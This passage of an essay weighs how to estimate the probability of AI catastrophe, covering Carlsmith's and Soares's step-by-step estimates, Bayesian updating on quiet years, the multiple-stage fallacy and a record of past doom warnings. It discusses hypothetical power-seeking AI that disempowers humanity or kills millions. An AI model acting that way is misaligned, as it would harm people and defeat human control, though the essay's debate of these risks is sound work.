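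The 2025 essay also calls catastrophic misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend, with disastrous results) a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help us find out whether it is. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. This comparison creates a problem for their earlier argument, because astronomers could justify the 2% while the risk was still speculative. Calling a risk speculative therefore doesn't rule out giving it a number. And if research can show whether the assumptions behind the danger hold, evidence can change a p(doom) after all.

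However, the 2025 essay predicts that the two camps' differences in worldview will probably persist whatever the evidence. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*.

### What refusing a number leaves open

Scott Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that a number is a clearer way to say "unlikely". For example, people are very unlikely to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, but the two are not equally unlikely, and percentages can express the difference.

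Alexander also denies that a probability shows how much its author knows. We would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, and we would give the same chance to a coin we suspect is biased if we had no idea which way. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind a number can ask the person who gave it. If people object to the word "probability" here, Alexander offers to call it "shmrobability" and use it the same way. The Cosmos Institute replies that people can't treat the number as a rough shorthand when challenged and then use it to calculate how to spend money.

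Alexander's best point is that nobody is completely ignorant about AI. He says that someone with no knowledge should put the chance of it destroying the world at 50%. Most people find that absurd, and he thinks this is because they know relevant facts, such as that the world has lasted a long time, that most technologies don't destroy it, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. The 50% starting point is questionable, since someone who divided the future into three outcomes instead of two could just as easily start at a third. But he is right that we can reject some numbers. A person might reasonably dismiss both 99% and one in a billion but have no good reason to prefer 2% to 10%, in which case they should give a wide range.

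Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander about the principle. Their argument is strong against anyone who treats an estimate of 10% as a measurement, but it applies equally to an estimate of 0.01%.

They don't always keep to this. Their 2024 essay concludes that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. Claiming that restrictions increase the risk doesn't require an exact figure for the total, but it does require judging which dangers are more likely. They also criticized Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, for calling herself a techno-optimist while giving a p(doom) of 15%. They said this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a limit of roughly 0.015%.

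Decisions can imply probabilities too. Suppose a government could halve the risk of a catastrophe by spending $10 billion, and it values the loss at $100 trillion. The expected benefit exceeds the cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.02%, since half of 0.02% of $100 trillion is $10 billion. A government that accepts these figures and still refuses to pay is acting as if the probability were lower, even if no one has stated a number. The refusal doesn't imply a low probability if the government doubts that the measure would work or expects it to do harm, and officials who reject this kind of calculation haven't committed themselves to any probability.

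The Cosmos Institute points out that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the chance of the next one. They can fund several approaches, start with cheap, reversible steps, and wait for specific warning signs before doing more. This makes the exact probability less important, but officials must still decide how much to spend and which signs to wait for. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million will choose differently from someone who thinks it is one in ten.

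## The case for judging the forecast on its own evidence

People who take doom forecasts seriously can accept much of the criticism so far. AI may be dangerous even if a forecaster has a bad record, friends who all share her opinion and an estimate she can't justify. Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, wrote of him that even a serial doom-monger can be right.

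That is true of any forecaster on any subject, so it is of limited use. We also need to know how much trust a person should lose when nothing happens after her warning, and whether we can assess her arguments without trusting her at all.

### Warnings that come too early

Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* addresses lost trust with the example of a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. His doctor warns him that 100 mg may not be safe, but he takes it and feels fine. She gives the same warning about 250 mg and then 500 mg, and he ignores her both times without harm. By then he thinks she is a fraud, so he takes 1,000 mg and dies.

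The doctor said each time, correctly, that nobody knew whether the dose was safe. She never predicted that 100 mg would kill him. Anyone who warns of a threshold without knowing where it lies will probably start too early, because the alternative is to start too late. Alexander was replying to people who argued that because earlier AI models had turned out to be safe, anyone worried about larger ones must be oversensitive. By the same reasoning, one could dismiss any repeated warning until the disaster happened.

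Alexander's defence covers only dangers that grow. A drug becomes more toxic as the dose rises, and an old man is more likely to die each year than the year before. Alexander contrasts these with his character Penny Panic, who warns before every election that the Republicans will rule as dictators if they win. Nothing makes a dictatorship more likely with each election, so the defence doesn't cover her warnings.

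AI is becoming more capable, which makes it more like the drug. Alexander says it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists. But an AI that can do serious harm can't necessarily kill everyone. And while any drug is lethal at some dose, people might learn to control AI as fast as it improves.

We can allow for this with a simple model. Suppose the lethal dose is equally likely to fall within any of the next six increases. The first increase then has a 1 in 6 chance of killing the patient. If he survives, the next has a 1 in 5 chance, then 1 in 4, and so on, so every safe dose raises the chance that the next one kills him. Now suppose there is also a 50% chance that no dose is lethal. The first increase then has a 1 in 12 chance of killing him, and after five safe increases the sixth has a 1 in 7 chance. Over those five increases, the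 chance that the drug will ever kill him has fallen from 1 in 2 to 1 in 7.

A critic of forecasts of AI catastrophe can reasonably find an uneventful history reassuring about the overall danger, but it doesn't follow that the next step in AI development is safer than the last one.

### How quickly a warner loses trust

Alexander also works out how strongly each step that passes without disaster should count as evidence. His example is the fear that Russia would use nuclear weapons if the United States sent Ukraine more powerful arms. Under one theory, each new weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear attack, and under the other it has no chance. If we start with even odds, three deliveries without an attack reduce the first theory's probability only to 48.5%, because 0.98³ is about 0.94 and 0.94 ÷ 1.94 is about 0.485.

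The table extends this to other claims. Each row starts at 50%, against a rival who says there is no danger at all.

| Claimed chance of disaster per step | After 1 quiet step | After 3 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.5% | 48.5% | 40% |
| 10% | 47% | 42% | 11% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% | 1 in a million |
| 90% | 9% | 0.1% | practically zero |

Steps that pass without catastrophe therefore discredit confident forecasters faster than cautious ones. If Yudkowsky meant his nanotechnology forecast with 90% confidence, its failure should have cut our trust in his forecasting from 50% to 9%. Hubinger's forecast of "more than 10%" within a decade is much more cautious. If we read it as about 1% a year, it would take 69 years without catastrophe to halve the odds in its favour. That protects him from unfair mockery, but it also means that if he is wrong, events are unlikely to show it within his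 lifetime.

When a forecaster is discredited, we should return to the estimate we held before we listened to her. In another of Alexander's examples, Penny puts the chance of dictatorship at 90% per term, and you had put it at 0.00001%. If you trust her judgment and your own equally, you settle on 45%. After three terms without a dictatorship, your estimate should fall to 0.09%, and it will keep falling towards your original figure. Similarly, when a pundit wrongly predicts that Fidel Castro is about to die, we should go back to the actuarial table. We have no such table for AI, which is why the disputes over priors matter so much.

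A step also has to test the forecast. The fact that the chatbots of 2022 didn't take over the world doesn't count against someone who thought they were far too weak to do so.

This creates a difficulty for people who give high numbers without dates. Suppose someone says there is a 95% chance that AI will kill us, but won't say when. She might mean about 5% a year for sixty years, in which case twenty years without a catastrophe should reduce our trust in her forecast from 50% to 26%. Or she might mean that nearly all the danger comes when somebody builds a superintelligence. Quiet years before then are not evidence either way, so her arguments are our only reason to believe her. She could give us another by saying what she expects to see before superintelligence is built, and how surprised she would be not to see it.

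### Alarm that we can already foresee

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He soon decided this was too low. He had given a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would be possible by then, so his 5% implied a risk of only about 8% if it was. When he imagined facing such AI, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. By May 2022 his estimate was above 10%.

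In a later essay, Carlsmith drew the general lesson that your estimate today should already reflect the evidence you expect to see. Suppose you are 80% sure that a coming model will be alarmingly clever. If it is, you will put the chance of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your estimate today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. Carlsmith worries that many people in this position would say 10% today and jump to 50% on the day of the release, even though they had expected most of what they learned from it.

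This follows from the rule that today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each one. The chance that your estimate will one day be ten times higher should therefore be at most 1 in 10. Anyone who accepts titotal's estimate of one in a million for AI catastrophe must be at least 99.99% sure they will never see evidence that would raise it to 1%. Sceptics who say they will worry when a leading journal publishes the argument should already be slightly worried, unless they are sure that no leading journal will publish it.

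A small rise in estimated risk can still be predictable. Carlsmith borrows Katja Grace's example of a boat on a river. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%. Someone who expects powerful AI and thinks it will probably be safe is in the same position, and can expect to become slightly more worried for a while.

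The rule applies equally to pessimists. Someone who is 99% sure of doom should think there is at most a 1 in 10 chance that their confidence will ever fall to 90%. Carlsmith also criticizes a worried acquaintance who would let experimental evidence raise their concern but would let only theoretical arguments lower it. If signs of misbehaviour in AI systems would raise your estimate of the risk, failing to find them has to lower it.

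Carlsmith's advice assumes that the later alarm would be justified. He admits that a passenger who is afraid of flying shouldn't expect a crash just because she knows she will panic on board. On AI, he tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more. But his future self may also have spent more years among worried friends, and if he expects their company to frighten him, that expectation gives him no reason to be frightened now.

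### Adding up the objections

To get an initial estimate, we have to look at the arguments, where people on opposite sides have used very similar arithmetic.

The political commentator Richard Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, argues that sceptics of AI doom need only one sound objection to be right, even if all their others fail. If ten objections each have a 20% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The doom forecast would then be about 89% likely to be wrong.

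He then lists eight objections of his own, with probabilities he says he made up. Five of them are that extra intelligence brings sharply diminishing returns (25%), that making AI safe will turn out to be easy (30%), that AI won't seek power unless somebody programs it to (25%), that AI research will stagnate indefinitely (35%) and that we misunderstand what intelligence is (35%). The other three get 10% each. The chance that all eight fail is 12%. After allowing for the possibility that nothing can be done, he ends with a 4% chance of a catastrophe we could prevent. He thinks this is high enough for some people to work on the problem.

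The calculation treats the objections as independent, but Hanania admits that they overlap. One way safety could be easy is that AI doesn't seek power by default. Diminishing returns to intelligence and a mistaken concept of intelligence are also similar objections. If we count each of these pairs once, at the higher of its two figures, the chance of doom rises from 12% to 22%. Hanania replies that he could more easily split his objections than combine them, which would make doom look less likely. But splitting an objection adds no evidence, so it shouldn't lower the estimate.

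We can't conclude much from the number of objections without knowing how they are related. If ten objections with a 20% chance each all stand or fall together, the forecast has only a 20% chance of being wrong. If no two of them can be true at once, their chances can't add up to more than 100%, so Hanania couldn't give all ten 20%. Each objection also has to be enough to defeat the forecast by itself. Diminishing returns to intelligence, for example, might shrink a superintelligence's advantage but still leave it large enough to cause a catastrophe.

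One of Hanania's readers pointed out that the same method can support the opposite conclusion. If AI could kill us in ten independent ways, each with a 20% chance, AI is 89% likely to kill us.

### Multiplying the steps

Carlsmith got his 5% by dividing the route to catastrophe into six steps and estimating the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
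|---|---|
| People can build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands what power would do for it | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build versions that won't seek power than versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
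| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | about 5% |

Carlsmith treated his estimate as a rough judgment rather than a measurement. It moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and ranged from 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for each step. He also had two doubts similar to those outside critics raise. The whole story felt like "a very specific way things could go", and most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI. He tried to allow for both in his numbers, so judging the arguments directly doesn't require ignoring selection effects.

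Yudkowsky distrusts this style of reasoning and calls its typical error the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver named six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave each one 50%, for a combined chance of about 2%. Once Trump had passed four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but the chance on prediction markets was 74%.

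Yudkowsky thinks people make three mistakes when they break a forecast into stages. They don't raise the probabilities of later stages enough to account for the earlier ones having happened. They forget that there may be other ways to reach the same result. And they tend to give each stage a middling probability, so listing enough stages can make any outcome look unlikely. Soares makes the last point about Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Someone who is reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.5% for six. He notes that Carlsmith's 5% falls between those two figures.

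The first error can be very large. Suppose half of possible worlds are badly run, and in those worlds each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening. In the well-run half, each step has a 10% chance. If we don't know which kind of world we live in, each step considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six gives 1.6%. The true probability of all six is about half of 0.9⁶, or 27%. Once four steps have happened, we almost certainly live in a badly run world, and the chance that the last two both happen is about 81%.

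Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Writing 50% in every row would therefore be a mistake. The correct probabilities in this example are about 50%, 82%, 89% and then 90% three times, and their product is 27%.

Jeff Kaufman, whom Yudkowsky had accused of the same fallacy for his estimate of the chances of reviving frozen bodies, replied that his number for each step did assume the earlier ones had happened. He wanted to see more examples of the method succeeding or failing before anyone called it a fallacy. In a discussion of his reply, a former participant in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. They were forecasting different kinds of questions from this one, but the method can't be hopeless if the best forecasters rely on it.

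Whether the method misleads in Carlsmith's case depends on how closely his steps are linked. A candidate who has won four contests is probably good at winning contests. It is less obvious that building powerful AI before 2070 would show that AI is hard to control, or that governments respond badly to danger. Carlsmith told Soares that these steps seemed mostly unrelated. He also argued that some claims do require a long chain of events, such as the claim that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Soares agreed that such claims exist, but still thought Carlsmith's numbers were far too low.

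The dispute continued over the book that Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2025. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog divided their argument into five stages and got a 2.6% chance of extinction or permanent loss of control through misaligned AI, which he still considered an outrageous risk. He knew about the fallacy, and said that he had made each number depend on the earlier ones. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that saying so doesn't ensure that the numbers are right. He also objected that the five stages left out some routes to disaster, such as people misusing an obedient AI or gradually losing their place to more competitive machines. (Bentham's Bulldog had given misuse a separate 8%.)

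### Listing what could go wrong

Soares thinks a fair test needs a chain of steps for survival as well as one for catastrophe. For example, survival might require at least twenty years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a research community that takes it seriously (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares used these numbers, which he didn't endorse, to show that moderate uncertainty produces a high risk when survival is the outcome with many requirements.

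Carlsmith answered that we may not need all three. For instance, we might survive with only ten years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If so, there are also several ways to survive, and multiplying the three probabilities understates our chance of survival.

Soares, writing as So8res (2022), later accepted a version of this criticism in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He listed many things that must go right, including that a leading organisation has a workable plan and enough time, researchers spot every fatal problem in advance, and managers can tell real solutions from fake ones. But he also wrote that success at one makes success at the others more likely, and that a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate probabilities. He kept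 his estimate of ruin above 90% mainly because he thinks humanity is generally incompetent. Most of his list repeats that judgment, so it adds less support for his estimate than it seems to.

titotal, commenting on that post, noticed that Soares had left out a premise altogether. The argument takes it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat us, and titotal thought this quite unlikely. So even a case with many routes to disaster may depend on a step that all the routes share. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* makes a similar observation about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It finds three explicit premises there: a superintelligence could destroy us, it would almost surely want something that does so as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. It also finds two further premises that the book barely defends.

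*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes a version of the fallacy that applies to long lists of dangers. Suppose ten routes to catastrophe can't happen together and each has a true probability of 2%, for a total of 20%. Someone who slightly overestimates each route, at 5%, gets 50%. People rarely do this sum openly. They just say that AI could go wrong in many ways, which leaves listeners with an unchecked impression of the total risk.

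Dividing time into periods can have the same effect. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% feels modest. This implies a 63% chance of extinction over the century. Giving 99% to each decade instead would imply about 10%. Harms meant this as a parody of the five-stage estimate, but the problem also applies to anyone who turns a vague worry into a yearly probability of extinction.

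The routes can also affect one another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a post of July 2026, notes that restricting access to powerful AI may reduce some dangers while making it easier for a few people to concentrate power. So we can't estimate the total risk by assuming that people will deal with each danger separately.

Each side is right about a different kind of argument. A forecaster can multiply the probabilities of steps that are all necessary, if each probability takes the earlier steps into account, and can add the probabilities of routes that are each sufficient, if no possibility is counted twice. The case for AI catastrophe involves both, because there are several ways to lose control of AI, but any of them would lead to catastrophe only if the AI were powerful enough and people failed to recover afterwards. A forecaster should therefore add the probabilities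 of the separate routes, then multiply the total by the probabilities of the shared steps.

### The step that matters most

The number of steps explains little of the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates. Carlsmith also wrote a three-step version of his argument, and Soares gave his own probabilities for the same steps.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build sufficiently advanced AI | 65% | 85% |
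| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| The dangerous ones permanently disempower humanity | 20% | 95% |
| All three | about 5% | 77% |

The first step raises Soares's total relative to Carlsmith's by a factor of 1.3, the second by a factor of 2.7 and the third by a factor of almost five. Soares got 69% when he tried the six-step version, so doubling the number of steps changed his answer much less than replacing his probabilities with Carlsmith's would.

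Their largest disagreement is about what would happen between the first serious AI disaster and the end of human control. Soares thinks that few systems would be capable of doing a trillion dollars of damage but not of killing everyone, so developers might pass through that range without any warning. He also expects people to waste any warning they get. He called Covid a $10 trillion warning about pandemics and bet that governments still wouldn't ban risky experiments on viruses.

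Carlsmith found the Covid example fairly convincing, but he also pointed to the strong public reaction to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change enough minds, but he doesn't expect one that large to leave anyone alive.

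Future events can tell us more about this disagreement than about a bare probability of 5% or 77%. A large but limited AI disaster would count against Soares's view that the range is narrow, and the response to it would show which of them had judged governments better. A long period without such disasters would tell us less, because Soares expects them to be rare even if he is right about the eventual outcome.

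## What the record of past warnings contains

The base-rate argument assumes that past warnings of disaster were nearly all false, but Alexander doubted that anyone had counted them. The table compares twelve well-known warnings on the same questions. These warnings aren't a fair sample, because people remember them for how they turned out.

| Who warned, and of what | Date and confidence | Other experts | What happened | What people did |
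|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley Baldwin, 1932: the next war will end European civilization | Next war; certain | Many politicians agreed | War killed about 7% of Europeans | Held disarmament talks, which failed |
| Bertrand Russell, 1963: humanity will probably not survive | By 2000; about 75% | No consensus | No nuclear war | Signed arms treaties |
| Paul Ehrlich, 1968: hundreds of millions will starve | 1970s; certain | No consensus | Famines killed far fewer | Promoted birth control, sometimes by force |
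| *The Limits to Growth*, 1972: population and industry will collapse if growth continues | Within a century; likely | Many economists objected | Not yet due | Passed pollution laws, some of them earlier |
| Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, 1974: chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators will thin the ozone layer | Over decades; amount uncertain | Manufacturers disputed it | The ozone layer thinned | Phased out the chemicals |
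| US health officials, 1976: a deadly flu may return | Next winter; possible | Most advisers agreed | No epidemic | Vaccinated 40 million people |
| Carl Sagan and colleagues, early 1980s: nuclear war would cause a global winter | No date; only if war comes | Divided | No nuclear war | Used it to argue for disarmament |
| Sagan and colleagues, 1991: burning oil wells in Kuwait will ruin Asian harvests | That year; likely | Divided | Local cooling; the monsoon came | Put out the fires by November |
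| Programmers, 1990s: old software will fail in 2000 | 1 January 2000; near certain without repairs | Agreed about the fault | Few serious failures | Repaired software worldwide |
| Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, 2008: it will make a black hole that swallows the Earth | At switch-on; possible | Physicists rejected it | No black hole | Published safety assurances |
| Health experts, 2010s: a respiratory pandemic will kill tens of millions | No date; serious threat | Broad agreement | Covid | Prepared little |
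| OpenAI, 2019: its model GPT-2 could help people mass-produce fake text | Soon; possible | Divided | Little known misuse of GPT-2 | Delayed the full release |

### War and nuclear winter

In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization. Landau-Taylor's Palladium essay quotes two other speakers from that year whose predictions were conditional. Clement Attlee (whom Landau-Taylor calls prime minister, though he did not take office until 1945) expected the end of civilization unless governments restrained air warfare. Frederick Seymour Cocks expected it if disarmament failed. Disarmament did fail, and bombers burned London, Dresden and Tokyo. Yet Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about the same share of Europeans as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century. The speakers were right that cities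 would be bombed but greatly overestimated the effect on civilization.

Russell put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving, which is a 25% chance of survival. Our survival therefore favours a forecaster who saw no danger over Russell by at most four to one. He also argued that the only possible outcomes were extinction, a return to barbarism or a world government. That argument clearly failed, because none of the three has happened.

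Nuclear winter is the hardest case to score. According to the theory, burning cities fill the air with soot, sunlight heats the soot until it rises above the rain that would wash it out, and the cloud then blocks sunlight for years. In 1990 Richard Turco and colleagues estimated in *Climate and Smoke* that land beneath the smoke could cool by 10 to 20°C on average. There has been no nuclear war, so this forecast can't have failed. Landau-Taylor says that the models behind it did badly in two real tests, the Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991 and Canadian wildfire smoke in 2017.

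He is right about Kuwait. On the day the first wells burned, Sagan said on television that the effects would resemble those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which ruined harvests in Europe and North America. But as Discover (1992) reported, most of the smoke rose only about two miles. It was about half as dark as expected, so it absorbed less heat, and it mixed with water instead of repelling it. Temperatures in Kuwait were sometimes 20°F below normal, but the monsoon that Sagan had feared for still came.

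Other forecasters had been more accurate. According to *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, the British Meteorological Office and researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expected a small effect on global temperatures. Livermore's Michael MacCracken compared the worst plausible cloud to a bad day at Los Angeles airport. The failure discredits Sagan's forecast more than the theory of nuclear winter, because the fires produced less than 1% of the smoke expected from a full nuclear war. Each well also gave off little heat compared with a burning city, and the wells were about a kilometre apart.

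The Canadian smoke partly supports the nuclear winter theory, a point Landau-Taylor doesn't mention. Yu, Toon and colleagues, in *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere*, tracked the plume with satellites and balloons. It rose from 12 to 23 km within two months because sunlight heated its soot, which made up only about 2% of the smoke. Nuclear winter models depend on smoke rising this way. But the smoke lasted about 150 days, whereas a standard model predicted about 250.

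Landau-Taylor is therefore right that the smoke cleared sooner than that model predicted, because the model left out the chemical reactions that destroy organic particles. But most studies of nuclear winter had assumed that these particles disappear almost at once, and they lasted for months. Brian Toon, one of the researchers, said in CIRES's *Persistent Plume* (2019) that nuclear winter might be somewhat shorter than the models predicted. Toon helped develop the theory, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he was conceding a point against it. The plume also rose much less than the 50 km or more that the models predict for smoke from burning cities.

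*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025) found large uncertainties at every step from detonation to famine, and neither confirmed nor rejected the theory of nuclear winter. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, while many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful ones, more than countries now have. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) finds that researchers agree that enough soot at high altitude would cool the planet but disagree about how much would get there. University scientists generally expect severe cooling, and scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons generally don't. Landau-Taylor is right that experts have no agreed case for a civilization-ending nuclear winter, but they also haven't agreed that one can be ruled out.

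### Ehrlich, Simon and *The Limits to Growth*

The most precise date in the record came from fears about population. In 1960 three scientists fitted a curve to past population growth and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. DeGeurin (2026) wrote about the date as it approached, in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, and it passed uneventfully three weeks ago. Nobody could have expected an infinite population, so the calculation is better read as showing that the trend had to break.

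Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* is a much clearer failure. He wrote in 1968 that it was too late to prevent mass starvation in the 1970s, but famines in that decade killed a small fraction of the number he expected. His defenders can't easily credit his warning with preventing the disaster, because plant breeders had already developed the high-yield wheat and rice that fed Asia. The alarm also did harm. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, recalls that he wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments to help India forcibly sterilize men.

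People often cite Ehrlich's bet with the economist Julian Simon as proof that he was wrong. In 1980 they bet on whether the real prices of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten would rise over ten years. Ehrlich expected a growing population to use up resources, while Simon expected people to find more or invent substitutes. The world's population grew by 800 million during the decade, but the metals became 36% cheaper and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque.

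Simon was partly lucky. Human Progress' *Luck or Insight* describes a study by Katherine Kiel and colleagues, who replayed the bet over 98 ten-year periods and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of them. Human Progress then used a modified method to make its own count for 1900 to 2019, and found that Simon won 69.9% of the time when war years were left out. Both percentages are less reliable than they look, because the periods overlap and a century contains only ten separate decades. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, whose analysis Marketplace (2025) discussed, found that the metals' prices had changed little over a century.

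That is a serious problem for anyone who expected metals to run out, since the economy grew enormously over the same century. But metal prices did not test Ehrlich's forecast of famine, because he could have won the bet without anybody starving.

Critics often list *The Limits to Growth* with Ehrlich's book, but its forecast runs until 2072 and hasn't failed yet. The 1972 book, by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a computer model to argue that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years and population and industry would probably then collapse. Landau-Taylor says that food, metals and fossil fuels have become more abundant since 1972, which is evidence against the model.

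He also counts pollution among the scares that came to nothing. But by his own account, wealthy countries made their industries install filters and treat their waste in the 1970s. If that is why the air and rivers are cleaner, people were right that pollution would get worse without action.

### Warnings that people acted on

Molina and Rowland's warning about the ozone layer is the clearest success in the table. They worked out in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The early simulations were very inaccurate, as Discover noted, but the mechanism was real. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to cut CFC production. We know this warning was correct because the damage began before anyone had done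 enough to stop it.

We have no such evidence for the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Many programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Programmers spent more than a decade fixing them, and a centre backed by the United Nations tracked each country's progress. By late 1999 most governments expected little trouble, though the public was still hearing warnings that planes would fall from the sky. Unrepaired systems did produce errors. But Italy and South Korea, which spent much less on repairs than the United States or Britain, also had few serious failures. Without the repairs there would probably have been a good deal more disruption, but not the collapse that the most alarming writers described.

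Experts had good reasons for the 1976 swine flu alarm, although it proved mistaken. A new strain resembling the 1918 virus infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner list the officials' reasons for expecting an epidemic, several of which were base rates. Scientists had never seen a new flu strain appear without a major epidemic, and epidemics seemed to come every eleven years, most recently in 1957 and 1968. President Ford ordered vaccine for the whole population. No epidemic followed, and the vaccination programme caused some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of danger.

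Experts kept warning of a pandemic, and eventually one came. Bill Gates said in 2015 that if anything killed ten million people in the coming decades, it would most likely be a virus. In September 2019 a monitoring board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank described a fast-moving respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. Covid killed fewer people, but it was the kind of disaster they had described. Someone who stopped listening to these warnings after the 1976 swine flu scare would have been right for over forty years but badly wrong about Covid.

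The warning about the Large Hadron Collider came from outside the field. A man in Hawaii who had worked in nuclear medicine sued to stop the machine, claiming that physicists had overlooked the risk of a black hole. CERN, the laboratory that built it, published the reasons this couldn't happen, and specialists in several branches of physics agreed.

### The search for false alarms about AI

Critics also say that people who worry about AI have already raised false alarms. Around the start of 2025, a writer who shares those worries looked for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had proved false. The critics cited none, and most pointed to calls for regulation, such as the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, which gave no date for any disaster. The writer then asked on Twitter for failed predictions and received none that met the standard.

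GPT-2 was the example people cited most readily. OpenAI held back the full model in February 2019 because the model might help people produce misleading text, and released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI never suggested that GPT-2 might end the world. Its caution looks excessive now, though people have since used better models in the ways it feared.

Other examples were more embarrassing. The Future Society, a think tank, classed models trained with as few as 10²³ arithmetic operations as potential threats to humanity if seriously misaligned, although companies had already released larger ones. The protest group StopAI reportedly demanded that developers delete every model above that size, because any of them might cause extinction. The writer couldn't confirm this, and argued that a proposal to regulate isn't a prediction. That is fair, but demanding that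 existing models be deleted makes sense only if they carry a substantial risk. The models have been used uneventfully, which counts against whoever made the demand.

The writer's search was small, reaching fewer than 10,000 people, many of them sympathetic to the cause. It also required forecasts to have a date, which worried researchers have often declined to give. This partly explains the lack of failed forecasts, since a forecast without a date could not count as failed. Yudkowsky's failed nanotechnology forecast did have a date, but it wasn't about AI.

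More forecasts will soon reach their deadlines. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton expected AI smarter than humans in five to twenty years, or between 2028 and 2043. Christiano's three-year period ends in late 2029. The writer accepted that if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appeared within ten years, it would be fair to say that the movement had cried wolf.

### How the count depends on the rule

Only two of the twelve warnings, Russell's and the one about the collider, were plainly about human extinction. Even with Baldwin's forecast about civilization, there are only three, and none came true. Laplace's rule would still give the next such warning a 1 in 5 chance of being right, so these cases alone can't justify a low prior.

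Including lesser disasters gives a longer record, but it also adds the warnings that came true. *The Limits to Growth* and nuclear winter remain undecided, which leaves ten cases. If a warning counts as correct only when the disaster happened roughly as described, only the pandemic warnings qualify, a rate of 10%. Counting the ozone warning, where a treaty prevented the worst of the damage, raises the rate to 20%. Counting Y2K, where programmers prevented failures, and Baldwin's warning that cities would be bombed raises it to 40%. The cases also overlap, since Sagan was behind two of the warnings and Ehrlich helped to spread the theory of nuclear winter.

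Hansen and Tickner report the most systematic count, which covers 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms about health or the environment. A case counted as a genuine false positive only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk didn't exist. Only four cases qualified: swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. The risk was real in about a third of the 88 cases, including acid rain, which damaged mountain forests in the eastern United States. The science was still unsettled in another third.

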